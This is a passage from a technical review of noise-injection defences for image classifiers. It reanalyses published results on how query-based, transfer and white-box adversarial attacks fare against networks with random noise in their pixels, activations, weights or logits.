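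A network trained with noise but deployed without it returns 2.00 and 1.98 every time, so an attacker needs only one query per image to compare the two values.

### Noise in hidden features

Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, calculated how often noise at a hidden layer reverses such a comparison. Let L be the correct class's lead, σ the noise level at the layer and τ the standard deviation of the attacker's random change to each pixel. To first order, the trial change shifts L by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation τ‖∇ₓL‖, where ∇ₓL is the gradient with respect to the pixels. The two noise draws shift the comparison by √2·σ‖∇ₕL‖, where ∇ₕL is the gradient with respect to the noisy activations. If s is the ratio of the noise's effect to the attacker's,

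s = √2·σ‖∇ₕL‖ / (τ‖∇ₓL‖)

P(wrong comparison) = ½ − arctan(1/s)/π

This gives a probability of 3% at s = 0.1, 25% at s = 1 and 47% at s = 10. The probability never exceeds one half, so beyond some point more noise reduces clean accuracy but barely confuses the attacker any further.

The formula also implies that, at the same σ, a network trained with noise gives the attacker clearer answers than one trained without it. Training with noise penalises sensitivity to the noisy layer, which makes ∇ₕL smaller and lowers s. However, a network trained this way can tolerate a larger σ.

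Nguyen and colleagues took networks trained without noise (VGG19, ResNet50 and two vision transformers, ViT and DeiT) and added Gaussian noise near the output at every prediction. They chose the noise strength by its effect on clean accuracy, allowing a drop of about one or two percentage points on ImageNet and two or four on CIFAR-10. They tested 1,000 images from each dataset with an L∞ budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. The table shows accuracy under attack for VGG19 on CIFAR-10, where the noise lowered clean accuracy from 96.3% to 94.9%. SignHunter is a score-based attack that searches for the best sign for each pixel's change, and RayS uses only the predicted class. The score-based attacks were limited to 10,000 queries per image.

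| Attack | Budget | No noise | Noise in hidden features |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 0.05 | 16.6% | 77.9% |
| Square | 0.05 | 0.1% | 58.4% |
| SignHunter | 0.05 | 0.3% | 42.4% |
| Square, averaging ten answers | 0.05 | – | 23.1% |
| SignHunter, averaging ten answers | 0.05 | – | 17.0% |
| RayS | 0.05 | 0.0% | 15.4% |
| PGD (white-box) | 0.03 | 3.7% | 6.1% |

For RayS the noise was slightly stronger, with a clean accuracy of 93.5%.

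The 58.4% accuracy under Square fell to 23.1% when the attacker spent the same number of queries on fewer, more reliable comparisons. PGD reduced accuracy to 6.1% at a smaller budget, so adversarial examples still exist for almost every image. The analysis by Nguyen and colleagues assumes that the noisy network's average output equals the original network's output, which means that every adversarial example for the original is also one for the noisy version. The noise makes those examples harder to find by querying. Preble and colleagues' noisy networks showed a similar gap between accuracy under Square and accuracy under a gradient-based attack.

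Noise raised the ViT's accuracy under PGD from 1.7% to 26.0%, but this result is less clear because the description of the test does not mention averaging the gradient over noise draws.

At equal clean accuracy, hidden noise was usually at least as good as pixel noise against the Square attack, but the margin varied widely. On CIFAR-10, with noise that lowered clean accuracy by about two points, VGG19's accuracy under attack was 58.4% with hidden noise and 27.1% with pixel noise. The margin was four points for ResNet50 and under two points for ViT and DeiT. Nguyen and colleagues link the difference to the ratio ‖∇ₕL‖/‖∇ₓL‖, which rose in VGG19 as an image moved towards an adversarial example but hardly changed in ResNet50 and DeiT.

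They also say that noise is consistently more effective in deeper layers, but their measurements do not quite support this. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 1,000 queries, when noise is added to one layer at a time and lowers clean accuracy by about four points.

| Network | Noisy layer | Square | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 1 | 41.0% | 28.7% |
| VGG19 | 8 | 68.9% | 46.4% |
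| VGG19 | 12 | 63.3% | 46.1% |
| VGG19 | 15 | 55.9% | 41.1% |
| ViT | 1 | 67.5% | 17.6% |
| ViT | 4 | 69.0% | 24.0% |
| ViT | 8 | 69.5% | 37.2% |
| ViT | 11 | 78.0% | 43.9% |

In VGG19, noise worked best in the middle layers. It worked worst in the first layer of both networks, whereas theory and most white-box experiments favour early noise. These findings are consistent because early noise during training can flatten more of the network, but the chance of a wrong answer to a query depends only on how strongly the noise disturbs the output.

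### Retests and attackers who adapt

Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, retested hidden-feature noise to compare it with their own defence. Nguyen and colleagues report the loss of accuracy but not σ, so Dashtbani and colleagues had to search for a noise level for each network. On CIFAR-10 they chose 0.35 for VGG-16, 0.7 for a Wide-ResNet and 2.5 for ResNet-18.

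In the retest, hidden noise had no clear advantage over pixel noise. Against VGG-16, the Square attack succeeded on 54% of images with hidden noise and 55% with pixel noise, but hidden noise lowered clean accuracy by 3.0 points and pixel noise by only 0.5. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded on 78% of images with hidden noise and 75% with pixel noise, while hidden noise lowered clean accuracy by only 0.2 points and pixel noise by 2.1. When the attacker averaged the model's answers at each step, Square's success rate against ResNet-18 with hidden noise rose from 59% with one answer to 72% with ten and 85% with 25.

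The theory for pixel noise is similar. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) showed that the protection depends on the ratio of the defender's noise to the attacker's trial change, so an attacker can respond by making larger trial changes. When the two were equal, at 0.01, NES almost never failed on CIFAR-10. Qin and colleagues say that earlier work overlooked this response and so overestimated the protection from small noise. They include *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021), which had reported that such noise could neutralise most of eight query attacks. But larger trial changes give a cruder estimate of the gradient. On ImageNet, raising them from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%.

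Qin and colleagues also argue that averaging helps the attacker only to a limited extent, because one term in their bound on the attacker's error remains however many answers the attacker averages. This argument is weak because the bound is an upper limit, so a term that remains in it does not show that the error itself remains. With unlimited repeated queries, the attacker would learn the noisy network's average score exactly and could attack it as a deterministic function.

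In their measurements with a fixed total of 10,000 queries, averaging ten answers cut Square's failure rate from 30% to 12% on CIFAR-10 and from 35% to 17% on ImageNet. It raised NES's failure rate on ImageNet from 76% to 78%. NES already averages over many random directions, so it probably benefited less than Square from repeating queries and was hurt more by taking fewer steps.

### Attacks that see only the label

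A decision-based attacker picks a direction and looks for the distance at which the predicted class changes, usually by repeatedly halving an interval. Live noise shifts that distance on every query. Suppose the boundary lies at a distance of 1.00 and the noise moves it with a standard deviation of 0.05. A query at 0.99 then returns the wrong class 42% of the time, and one at 0.95 does so 16% of the time. A single wrong answer makes the attacker discard the half of the interval that contains the boundary. This is why the Boundary attack had so little success in Dziedzic and Krishnan's tests, where the attacker did not repeat queries.

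Farther from the boundary, labels are more reliable than scores. At a distance of 0.80, the noise changes the label in about three of every 100,000 draws but disturbs the scores in every draw. That may explain why RayS, which uses only labels, reduced the noisy VGG19's accuracy much more than Square, which uses scores. RayS left an accuracy of 15.4%, while Square left 62.8% with nearly the same noise. ResNet50 with hidden noise kept 14.4% under RayS. SignFlip, which also uses only labels, was far less effective, leaving 76.5% on VGG19 and 82.5% on ResNet50. Robust accuracy can be no higher than the accuracy under the strongest attack, so the RayS figures are the ones to use.

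### Defences that alter only the scores

Some recent defences reduce the success of score-based attacks without changing the predicted class. Random logit scaling, by Dashtbani and colleagues, draws a random positive number for each query and multiplies all the logits by it. The order of the logits stays the same, so clean accuracy cannot fall, but the gaps between the probabilities change unpredictably. An earlier method, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), reshapes the scores so that in places the predicted class's lead over the other classes seems to grow when it is shrinking.

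In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) use the network's own gradients to slightly alter the probabilities returned for each query, so that the gradient an attacker estimates from them points away from the true one. The method keeps the top class and limits the total change in the probabilities. The same image always gets the same altered probabilities, so an attacker cannot remove the distortion by averaging repeated queries. The table gives the attack success rates they report for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 queries and a budget of 0.05.

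| Defence | Loss of clean accuracy | Square | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| Pixel noise, σ = 0.01 | 1 point | 80.5% | 66.5% |
| Logit noise, σ = 1 | 0.6 points | 64.1% | 38.8% |
| Random logit scaling | 0 | 47.3% | 21.1% |
| AAA | 0.1 points | 43.4% | 32.1% |
| Gradient confusion | 0 | 30.7% | 14.5% |

Javeri and colleagues list hidden-feature noise among their baselines but give no figures for it in their main results. Dashtbani and colleagues tested the same architecture with 10,000 queries, and the Square attack succeeded on 71% of images with hidden noise and 43% with the widest range of logit scaling. Noise inside the network is therefore no longer the strongest defence against score-based attacks, and unlike random logit scaling and gradient confusion, it reduces clean accuracy somewhat. The two groups share an author, and each reports that its own method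 does best overall. On ImageNet with a vision transformer, AAA did better than gradient confusion against Square.

Adaptive attacks weaken these defences too. Dashtbani and colleagues modified Square to reverse direction whenever it stopped making progress, which raised its success rate against AAA from 46% to 81%. More simply, an attacker can ignore the scores, as RayS does. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, RayS reduced the accuracy of VGG19 and ResNet50 defended by AAA to 0.1%, practically the same as with no defence.

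Resistance to Square or NES does not show that activation noise has improved the decision boundary, since random logit scaling more than halves Square's success without moving the boundary.

### Training-only noise under query attacks

A network trained with noise but run without it always gives the same answer to the same query, so randomness cannot mislead a black-box attack. If training-only noise makes label-only attacks fail, it must have changed the decision boundary. Score-based attacks are a weaker test of this because they can also stall when the scores are almost flat, or when the network is so confident that its probabilities round to 0 and 1.

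These experiments directly test training-time noise only on the pixels. Nguyen and colleagues added noise to the hidden layers only at inference. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned networks with Gaussian augmentation and attacked them with the noise off. They also attacked versions with the noise on. The table gives the share of attacks that failed against a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10, at a perturbation budget of 0.05. The attacker could tune the size of the trial changes and average up to ten answers.

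| Network | Clean accuracy | NES | SignHunter | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.6% | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| Noise in training only | 91.7% | 41% | 3% | 6% |
| Live noise only, σ = 0.02 | 93.6% | 5% | 23% | 12% |
| Noise in training, live noise of σ = 0.05 | 92.4% | 52% | 41% | 38% |

Training-only noise stopped two-fifths of the NES attacks but almost none of the stronger ones. It did slow the stronger attacks, and the average successful Square attack took 581 queries instead of 137. This suggests that the weights had changed in a useful way, but not enough to eliminate adversarial examples within the perturbation budget. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained with pixel noise but attacked with the noise turned off did no better than the ordinary network against Square and SignHunter. That comparison used a large budget (0.05) and did not include small ones, where theory mainly predicts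 gains.

The last row combines noise training with live noise. Training let the network tolerate more than twice as much live noise, and the Square attack failed three times as often as it did with live noise alone. Most of that protection disappears when the live noise is turned off.

### Transfer attacks

Transfer attacks build the adversarial image on another network without querying the target, so noise in the target's answers cannot mislead the attacker during that process. Noise left on at test time can still push an image back across the decision boundary if it lies only just beyond it. Noise used only in training can help by moving the boundary farther from the image or by making the network's mistakes different from those of the network the attacker used. Only moving the boundary would also stop a white-box attack.

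*Implicit Generative Modeling of Random Noise during Training improves Adversarial Robustness* (Panda and Roy, 2019) reports large gains against transfer attacks, but its method only loosely resembles activation noise. The method multiplies each training image, pixel by pixel, by one of 64 patterns. The patterns start as random numbers between 0.8 and 1, and training adjusts them together with the weights. At test time, the average of the 64 patterns multiplies every image, so the "noise" becomes a fixed input mask and the deployed network is deterministic.

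The table gives accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.1 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other datasets. The transfer attacks used images made with a separate network trained without the patterns.

| Dataset and training | Clean | Transfer, fewer steps | Transfer, more steps | White-box, fewer steps | White-box, more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.1% | 75.0% | 74.5% | 22.3% | below 5% |
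| MNIST, learned patterns | 99.2% | 80.5% | 80.0% | 29.4% | below 5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 88.8% | 16.2% | 7.5% | below 5% | below 5% |
| CIFAR-10, learned patterns | 87.1% | 72.6% | 37.0% | 8.8% | below 5% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 71.0% | 42.7% | 40.5% | below 5% | below 5% |
| CIFAR-100, learned patterns | 69.4% | 62.9% | 62.3% | 19.0% | below 5% |

The attacks used 40 or 100 steps on MNIST and 7 or 20 on the other two datasets. On CIFAR-10, going from 7 steps to 20 halved the accuracy under transfer attacks, and a longer attack might have lowered it further. With white-box access, the 20-step attack succeeded on nearly every image that the transferred attack failed on, so the decision boundary almost certainly still lies close to those images. Most of the transfer gain must therefore come from the network making different mistakes from the source network, rather than from having fewer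 adversarial examples near each image. Shafahi and colleagues' MNIST network trained with pixel noise showed the same pattern.

Panda and Roy say that their method alone is not a strong defence against either kind of attack. They also argue that training the patterns is essential and that ordinary random noise on the images does not produce the same robustness, so their results are poor evidence for Gaussian activation noise.

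### When a black-box attack beats a white-box one

A white-box attacker can run any query attack on a private copy of the network, without a query limit. The best white-box attack is therefore at least as strong as the best black-box one. If a network is more accurate under PGD than under Square or a transfer attack with the same perturbation budget, PGD has missed adversarial examples. Dhillon and colleagues' pruned network showed this warning sign before Athalye and colleagues broke it.

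A black-box attack can also appear stronger than a white-box attack on a random network because of how the test counts successes. Suppose the network misclassifies a clean image on 2% of noise draws. An attacker who submits that image unchanged 100 times has an 87% chance of seeing at least one error. If the query attack stops at the first error and the white-box PGD test uses only one final prediction, the query attack will look stronger even though PGD is working correctly.

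Nguyen and colleagues guarded against this by running each candidate nine more times and counting a success only if most of the predictions were wrong. When they counted a single wrong prediction as a success instead, the accuracy of a ViT with hidden noise under the Square attack on ImageNet fell from 60.2% to 44.8%. The stricter count shows whether the attacker has found a reliable adversarial example, but the looser one is more relevant where a single error is enough to cause harm, such as when one forged image gets past a filter.

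An evaluation can be unsound even when white-box attacks do more damage than black-box attacks, as they usually do, because noise at inference can hinder query attacks so much that even a weak white-box attack beats them. A network trained with noise and deployed without it gives the same answer on every run, so lucky noise draws cannot explain a black-box attack doing more damage. If RayS or Square finds errors on images that PGD failed to break at the same budget, the robust accuracy measured with PGD is too high.

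## Noise added on top of adversarial training

Many of the best-known results for noisy networks come from networks that were also trained on adversarial examples. Citing them as evidence about ordinary training credits the noise with whatever adversarial training contributed. *Enhance DNN Adversarial Robustness and Efficiency via Injecting Noise to Non-Essential Neurons* (Liu, Gagnon and colleagues, 2024) describes two such methods, Parametric Noise Injection and Learn2Perturb, as noise injection without mentioning the adversarial training. The omission matters because adversarial training is a strong defence on its own, and it beat hidden-layer noise in Preble and colleagues' tests.

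To isolate the effect of the noise, a study must compare a plain adversarially trained network with the noisy network, and test the noisy network with its noise both on and off. Only some of the papers report all three results.

### Learning how much noise to add

He, Rakin and Fan (2019), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, let training choose the noise level. They replace each value v in a layer with

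v′ = v + α·η, with η drawn from N(0, s²)

Here s is the standard deviation of all the values (activations or weights) in that layer, and α is a trainable scale, usually one per layer. If a layer's activations have a standard deviation of 2 and α is 0.25, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Enlarging the activations tenfold also enlarges the noise tenfold, so training cannot make the noise relatively smaller by rescaling the activations, though it can by reducing α.

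For each noise draw, the gradient for α is the sum over the layer of the gradient at each noisy value times that value's noise:

∂L/∂α = Σ_i (∂L/∂v′_i)·η_i

The optimiser then updates α with momentum, like any other parameter:

V ← m·V + ∂L/∂α, then α ← α − r·V

where m is the momentum and r the learning rate. He and colleagues exempt α from weight decay, which would pull it towards zero.

Under ordinary training, the noise scale α shrinks almost to zero because of the hidden penalty. Noise with standard deviation α·s adds about (α²s²/2)·tr(∇²L) to the average loss. The slope of this term with respect to α is α·s²·tr(∇²L), so each update lowers α wherever the loss curves upwards on average. In a ResNet-20 with weight noise, trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, the scales started at 0.25 and ended between 0.001 and 0.009 in all 20 layers. The network had 92.11% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy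 under PGD, the same as an undefended network. Arous and colleagues' learned σ did not vanish, but their loss could reward noise directly.

Adversarial training changes how much noise remains after training. He et al. gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on PGD examples, and left the noise on while generating the examples. In the first five convolutions α then settled between 0.05 and 0.77, while in later layers it never exceeded 0.033. Noise can disrupt an adversarial image and so lower its loss, which probably explains why some noise remained. When they generated the examples without noise, one layer's α reached 5.86, clean accuracy fell to 71.00% and accuracy under PGD fell to 18.11%.

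### The share owed to noise

The table compares adversarially trained ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, under seven steps of PGD at 8/255.

| Noise in training | Clean, noise on | PGD, noise on | Clean, noise off | PGD, noise off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 83.84% | 39.14% |
| Activations | 85.22% | 43.83% | 85.20% | 33.93% |
| Weights | 84.89% | 45.94% | 85.48% | 31.45% |
| Input | 85.10% | 43.25% | 84.82% | 34.87% |

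An undefended ResNet-20 scores 0% under this attack. Adversarial training alone raises the score to 39.1%, and adding activation noise raises it a further 4.7 points, to 43.8%, while the noise is on. With the noise off, the same network scores 5.2 points lower than the network adversarially trained without noise. Weight noise produces both a larger gain when on and a larger loss when off. He and colleagues also tested weight noise in six other ResNets of different depths and widths. With the noise off, five of them scored below plain adversarial training. The exception was the deepest, ResNet-56, which scored 41.6%, compared with 40.1% for plain adversarial training.

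These results are evidence against adding training-only noise to adversarial training. One likely cause is that noise weakens the attack used in training, so the network learns from easier adversarial examples. That would explain why its clean accuracy rises while its robustness without noise falls. Weighting clean images equally may also contribute, if the plain network trained only on adversarial examples.

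He and colleagues ran two black-box tests on ResNet-18. In the transfer test, they made adversarial images on a plain adversarially trained network and tested them on a noisy one, and vice versa. The network with activation noise kept 74.67% accuracy on the plain network's images, and the plain network kept 75.86% on the noisy network's. For weight noise, the figures were 75.13% and 75.23%. They read this symmetry as a sign that noise hardly weakens PGD. But in both directions the transferred images were much less damaging than white-box attacks, so the test is not very sensitive.

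The other test used ZOO, a score-based attack that estimates gradients from differences between the network's outputs. It succeeded on nearly 80% of images against adversarial training alone, 69.61% with activation noise added, 57.72% with weight noise and 50.00% with both. With only 200 test images, each rate is uncertain by about three points. He and colleagues concluded that activation noise alone fails to resist ZOO. Because the noise was still on during the attack, even the larger reductions are weak evidence about the decision boundary.

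### Retests of Parametric Noise Injection

He et al. argued that random gradients were not the main source of their gain. Their method passed the five checks for gradient obfuscation suggested by Athalye et al., and in their tests it outperformed plain adversarial training even at 100 PGD steps. However, He et al. did not average the gradient over noise draws.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues combined activation noise with adversarial training in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, each with the same perturbation budget they later used to attack it. The attack was ten-step PGD with five restarts, using either one noise draw per step or the average of 25.

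| Budget | Noise | Clean | PGD, one draw | PGD, 25 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | None | 82.90% | 65.44% | unchanged |
| 2/255 | Activations | 85.06% | 66.74% | 59.04% |
| 2/255 | Weights | 83.16% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| 4/255 | None | 78.12% | 50.94% | unchanged |
| 4/255 | Activations | 82.08% | 55.12% | 42.64% |
| 4/255 | Weights | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |

Activation noise seems to help with one noise draw, but with 25 draws it lowers robustness by 6.4 points at the smaller budget and 8.3 at the larger. The same reversal occurred in every variant tested, including those with a separate scale for each channel, and in a vision transformer with weight noise, though there the loss was only one or two points. The noisy ResNets again had higher clean accuracy and lower robustness than the plain ones, as one would expect from weaker adversarial training.

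*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) recommends averaging gradients over repeated random draws when attacking any randomised defence, because an iterative attack needs a stable gradient. Averaging the results of many failed attacks does not stabilise the gradient.

The loss surface can be too rough for gradient-based attacks even when they use EOT. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, by Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues, therefore also averages over nearby images. At each step, the attack adds Gaussian noise to the current image m times, computes the gradient at each copy for n draws of the network's own noise, and follows the mean of all m·n gradients. The table gives accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

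| Defence | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Smoothed PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric Noise Injection | 49.4% | 31.4% | 13.7% |
| Learn2Perturb | 56.1% | 20.5% | 18.2% |

The drop between 10 and 100 steps contradicts He and colleagues' finding that accuracy levels off after 40 steps. The lowest figures are also surprisingly low for adversarially trained networks, since even He and colleagues' networks with noise off kept at least 31% accuracy under their short attack. Eustratiadis and colleagues did not run the same attacks on an adversarially trained network without noise, so their results show how far the original figures overstate robustness, but not how much the noise raises or lowers it.

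Some random defences do better in such tests. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) reports that EOT was no stronger than ordinary PGD against its network, which uses randomness at test time. Accuracy also remained stable under attacks with 1,000 steps and ten restarts, and gradient-based attacks did more damage than Square. These results are reasonable evidence that randomness was not blocking the gradient, although EOT would not reveal the kind of roughness that Eustratiadis and colleagues attack.

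### Learn2Perturb

In *Learn2Perturb*, Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues (2020) tried to stop the learned noise from fading, which they found still happened in Parametric Noise Injection despite adversarial training. They gave every element of a layer's output its own noise level θ instead of sharing one scale across the layer. They trained the network for 20 epochs without noise, then alternated between updating the weights and updating the noise levels, keeping the other fixed each time.

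The loss for the noise levels θ includes a term that rewards noise, −γ·√θ/τ, where γ is a small constant and τ grows slowly during training. This term pushes θ upwards with a strength of γ/(2τ√θ), which is ten times as large at θ = 0.01 as at θ = 1. It therefore mainly keeps small noise levels from falling to zero, and its effect weakens as τ grows. A fixed minimum also keeps every θ above zero. The network trains equally on clean and PGD examples, and the noise stays on at test time.

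The Learn2Perturb abstract reports networks that are "4-7% more robust" than those trained with Parametric Noise Injection. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained with Learn2Perturb reached 56.06% accuracy under seven-step PGD, compared with 49.42% for Parametric Noise Injection and 43.9% for adversarial training alone. Clean accuracy was 85.30%, 87.21% and 85.46% respectively. When the attack averaged gradients over 80 noise draws, accuracy fell to 53.34% for Learn2Perturb and 48.65% for Parametric Noise Injection.

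At least some entries in the published comparisons are probably copying errors. One table lists the same accuracy under PGD, 54.62 ± 0.06%, for ResNets with 32, 44 and 56 layers, both for Learn2Perturb and for a competing method. Another table lists 54.84% for the 56-layer Learn2Perturb network.

Jeddi and colleagues did not test their networks with the noise off. Their transfer results are a useful substitute because the attack images are made without using the target network's noise. The table gives accuracy on PGD images made on two other adversarially trained networks, one with Parametric Noise Injection and one with random weights (Adv-BNN).

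| Target architecture | Source of the images | Adversarial training alone | Learn2Perturb |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Parametric Noise Injection | 63.04% | 59.31% |
| ResNet-20 | Adv-BNN | 72.02% | 69.25% |
| ResNet-18 | Parametric Noise Injection | 67.09% | 64.61% |
| ResNet-18 | Adv-BNN | 71.23% | 68.75% |

Learn2Perturb is 2.5 to 3.7 points worse every time, although its clean accuracy is almost the same. If its weights left fewer adversarial examples near each image, we would expect it to do better here too. The C&W results are consistent with this. When the attack stopped just past the decision boundary, Learn2Perturb kept 83.6% accuracy and Parametric Noise Injection kept 66.9%. When the attack had to push images further past the boundary, their accuracy fell to 34.8% and 0.8% respectively. Much of the apparent protection came from noise moving barely adversarial images back across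 the boundary.

This, together with the fall to about 20% under 100-step PGD, leaves little support for the original gain. Both methods are now of historical interest, and their headline figures are not good current estimates of how far noise can improve robustness.

### Approximate neurons and resampled statistics

The method of Liu, Gagnon and colleagues starts from an adversarially trained network and replaces most of its activations with estimates that take less computation. For each layer, it compresses the input with a random matrix and trains a low-precision layer to predict the outputs. It then computes exact values for the outputs predicted to be largest and uses the predictions for the rest. The noise is therefore approximation error, not a random number added to an activation.

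On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 had 81.71% clean accuracy and 48.85% accuracy under AutoAttack before its activations were approximated. With 90% of them approximated, clean accuracy was 82.37% and accuracy under AutoAttack was 64.65%. With 99% approximated, the figures were 79.47% and 67.07%.

At 99%, accuracy was 74.61% under single-step FGSM and 74.55% under twenty steps of PGD. The extra steps lowered accuracy by 4.6 points in the original network, so the gradient had evidently become a poor guide for the attack. Choosing the largest activations introduces jumps into the function, which make it hard to attack using gradients even without fresh randomness. The accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defence that also keeps only the largest activations, fell from 48.2% to 30.7% when Eustratiadis and colleagues smoothed their 100-step attack. Liu, Gagnon and colleagues could test their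 own network with adversarial images built on the original network, whose activations theirs approximates.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness*, add Gaussian noise to the mean and standard deviation of each channel's activations. Their module computes both statistics for each image, across all positions, and scales the noise to how much each statistic varies across the batch. It then shifts and rescales all positions in the channel together to match the noisy values.

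Fine-tuning an adversarially trained network with this module raised its accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 from 46.82% to 47.10% at best, and lowered clean accuracy from 84.03% to 83.01%. Seven of the 15 settings tested lowered accuracy under AutoAttack. The researchers call the improvement very limited.

The same module looks far stronger without adversarial training. With the noise on during both training and testing, it raised a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under ten-step PGD from 5.27% to 68.98%. But on MNIST, a network that used the module only in training was about as vulnerable to FGSM as the baseline. Some adversarially trained networks with the module scored slightly higher under C&W than on clean images, which suggests that the attack was failing. Almost all of the benefit therefore depends on having the noise on at test time, and very little of it remains under AutoAttack.

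### DIGN: pixel noise and trained adapters

Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *DIGN*, report much larger gains and take the method apart more thoroughly. DIGN is not activation noise. It adds Gaussian noise to the pixels and trains small extra parts inside the network to cope with it:

1. Train a network adversarially in the usual way. The main version uses TRADES, which rewards correct answers on clean images and penalises any change in the prediction under attack.
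2. Freeze all its weights and batch-normalisation statistics.
3. Before each ReLU, insert an adapter for every channel. An adapter is a tiny network that takes one number u and returns a correction f(u), so the layer outputs ReLU(u + f(u)). All corrections start at zero.
4. Train only the adapters, with pixel noise of σ = 0.1 and with adversarial examples from ten-step PGD that averages four noise draws.
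5. After training, smooth each noisy image with 50 passes of a bilateral filter, which blurs small variations but preserves edges.

The adapters increase the parameter count of the main network, a 28-layer Wide-ResNet, by about 6%. The deployed network makes one random prediction per image, without voting. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Network | Noise at test time | Clean | AutoAttack |
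|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained baseline | Off | 82.19% | 46.99% |
| Baseline with noise added, no adapters | On | – | 39.04% |
| Adapters trained without noise | Off | – | 45.45% |
| Whole network trained from scratch with noise and adapters | On | 84.21% | 45.95% |
| Frozen network, adapters trained with noise | On | 82.97% | 69.99% |
| The same network, noise removed | Off | 81.90% | 37.38% |
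| Full method, with filter | On | 82.31% | 76.11% |

Adding noise to the baseline without further training lowers accuracy by eight points. Training the adapters with noise then raises accuracy to almost 70%, but removing the noise lowers it to 37.38%, nearly ten points below the network that Ye and colleagues started from. As in Parametric Noise Injection, training with noise on top of adversarial training left the network less robust once the noise was removed.

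The AutoAttack used was not the same in every row. For networks with noise, it consisted of two untargeted versions of self-adjusting PGD, with gradients averaged over 20 noise draws. For deterministic networks, it consisted of one of these versions and another that targets particular wrong classes. Neither set included the gradient-free part of AutoAttack. The difference in attacks may explain some of the 33-point gap between noise on and noise off, though probably not most of it.

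The full method also raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 23.20% to 46.16% on CIFAR-100, and from 15.43% to 35.47% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Clean accuracy fell by 4.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 5.3 points on Tiny-ImageNet. Of the noise levels Ye and colleagues tried without the filter, σ = 0.1 gave the highest accuracy under PGD on both CIFAR datasets.

### A harder network to fool, or a more expensive one to attack

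Ye and colleagues attribute the gain to how the gradient changes from one noise draw to the next. For each of 100 images, they drew noise 32 times and measured the cosine between pairs of gradients. A cosine of 1 means two gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

| Network | Mean absolute cosine | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline with noise added | 0.429 | 39.04% |
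| Trained from scratch with noise | 0.507 | 45.95% |
| DIGN without filter | 0.020 | 69.99% |

Two random directions in a space of 3,072 pixel values have a mean absolute cosine of about 0.014, so DIGN's gradients point in almost unrelated directions. Noise brings no gain over the baseline in the two networks whose gradients agree and are therefore easy for an attacker to follow.

Ye and colleagues give a sound reason why disagreement between the gradients for different noise draws could mean real robustness. The attacker must choose one perturbation before the network draws its noise. To first order, that perturbation can raise the average loss by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of the average gradient's entries. If the gradients for different draws mostly cancel, no single perturbation raises the average loss much, even though each draw has a harmful perturbation of its own.

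The same cancellation also means that estimating the average gradient takes many draws. DIGN's mean signed cosine is 0.00095. If all the gradients had the same length, their average would be about 3% as long as a single gradient, and the random error after 20 draws would be about seven times as long as that average. Reducing the error to the length of the average would take roughly 1,050 draws. For the baseline with noise, 20 draws reduce the error to about a quarter of the average gradient's length. These figures are rough, and an attack with many steps also averages over its steps, but they suggest that 20 draws are far too few to test DIGN properly.

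The measured EOT curve supports this concern. Without the filter, accuracy under 20-step PGD was 74.90% with five draws, 70.33% with 20 and 68.67% with 30. That is a loss of two to three points per doubling, with no sign of levelling off. If the trend continued to 1,050 draws, accuracy would be around 55%. Such a long extrapolation is only an illustration, but a fall to that level would remove more than half of the gain over the baseline.

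The noise also cannot simply mask the attack. An L∞ change of 8/255 can have an L2 length of up to 1.74, more than 17 times the standard deviation of the noise in any one direction. At that length, noisy copies of the clean and attacked images hardly overlap, so any real protection must come from how the network processes noisy images.

Ye and colleagues reply with three further tests, all on the complete system with the filter:

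- Accuracy under PGD fell only from 80.49% with five draws to 79.67% with 30, and levelled off after ten.
- The Square attack left 75.69%. Each image allowed up to 5,000 score queries, and each query averaged 20 predictions.
- An adaptive attack left 75.81%. It switched the noise off while building the adversarial image, kept the filter, and treated the filter as having no effect when computing gradients. Ye and colleagues then tested the images with the noise on.

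The adaptive attack is the best evidence that the noise does more than make ordinary adversarial examples harder to find. With the noise off, gradients are exact, so if that were the noise's only effect, images made this way should have fooled the noisy network far more often. But the attack took only 20 steps from a single starting point. The adapters had also been trained only on noisy images, so they may have different weaknesses on noise-free images than in use.

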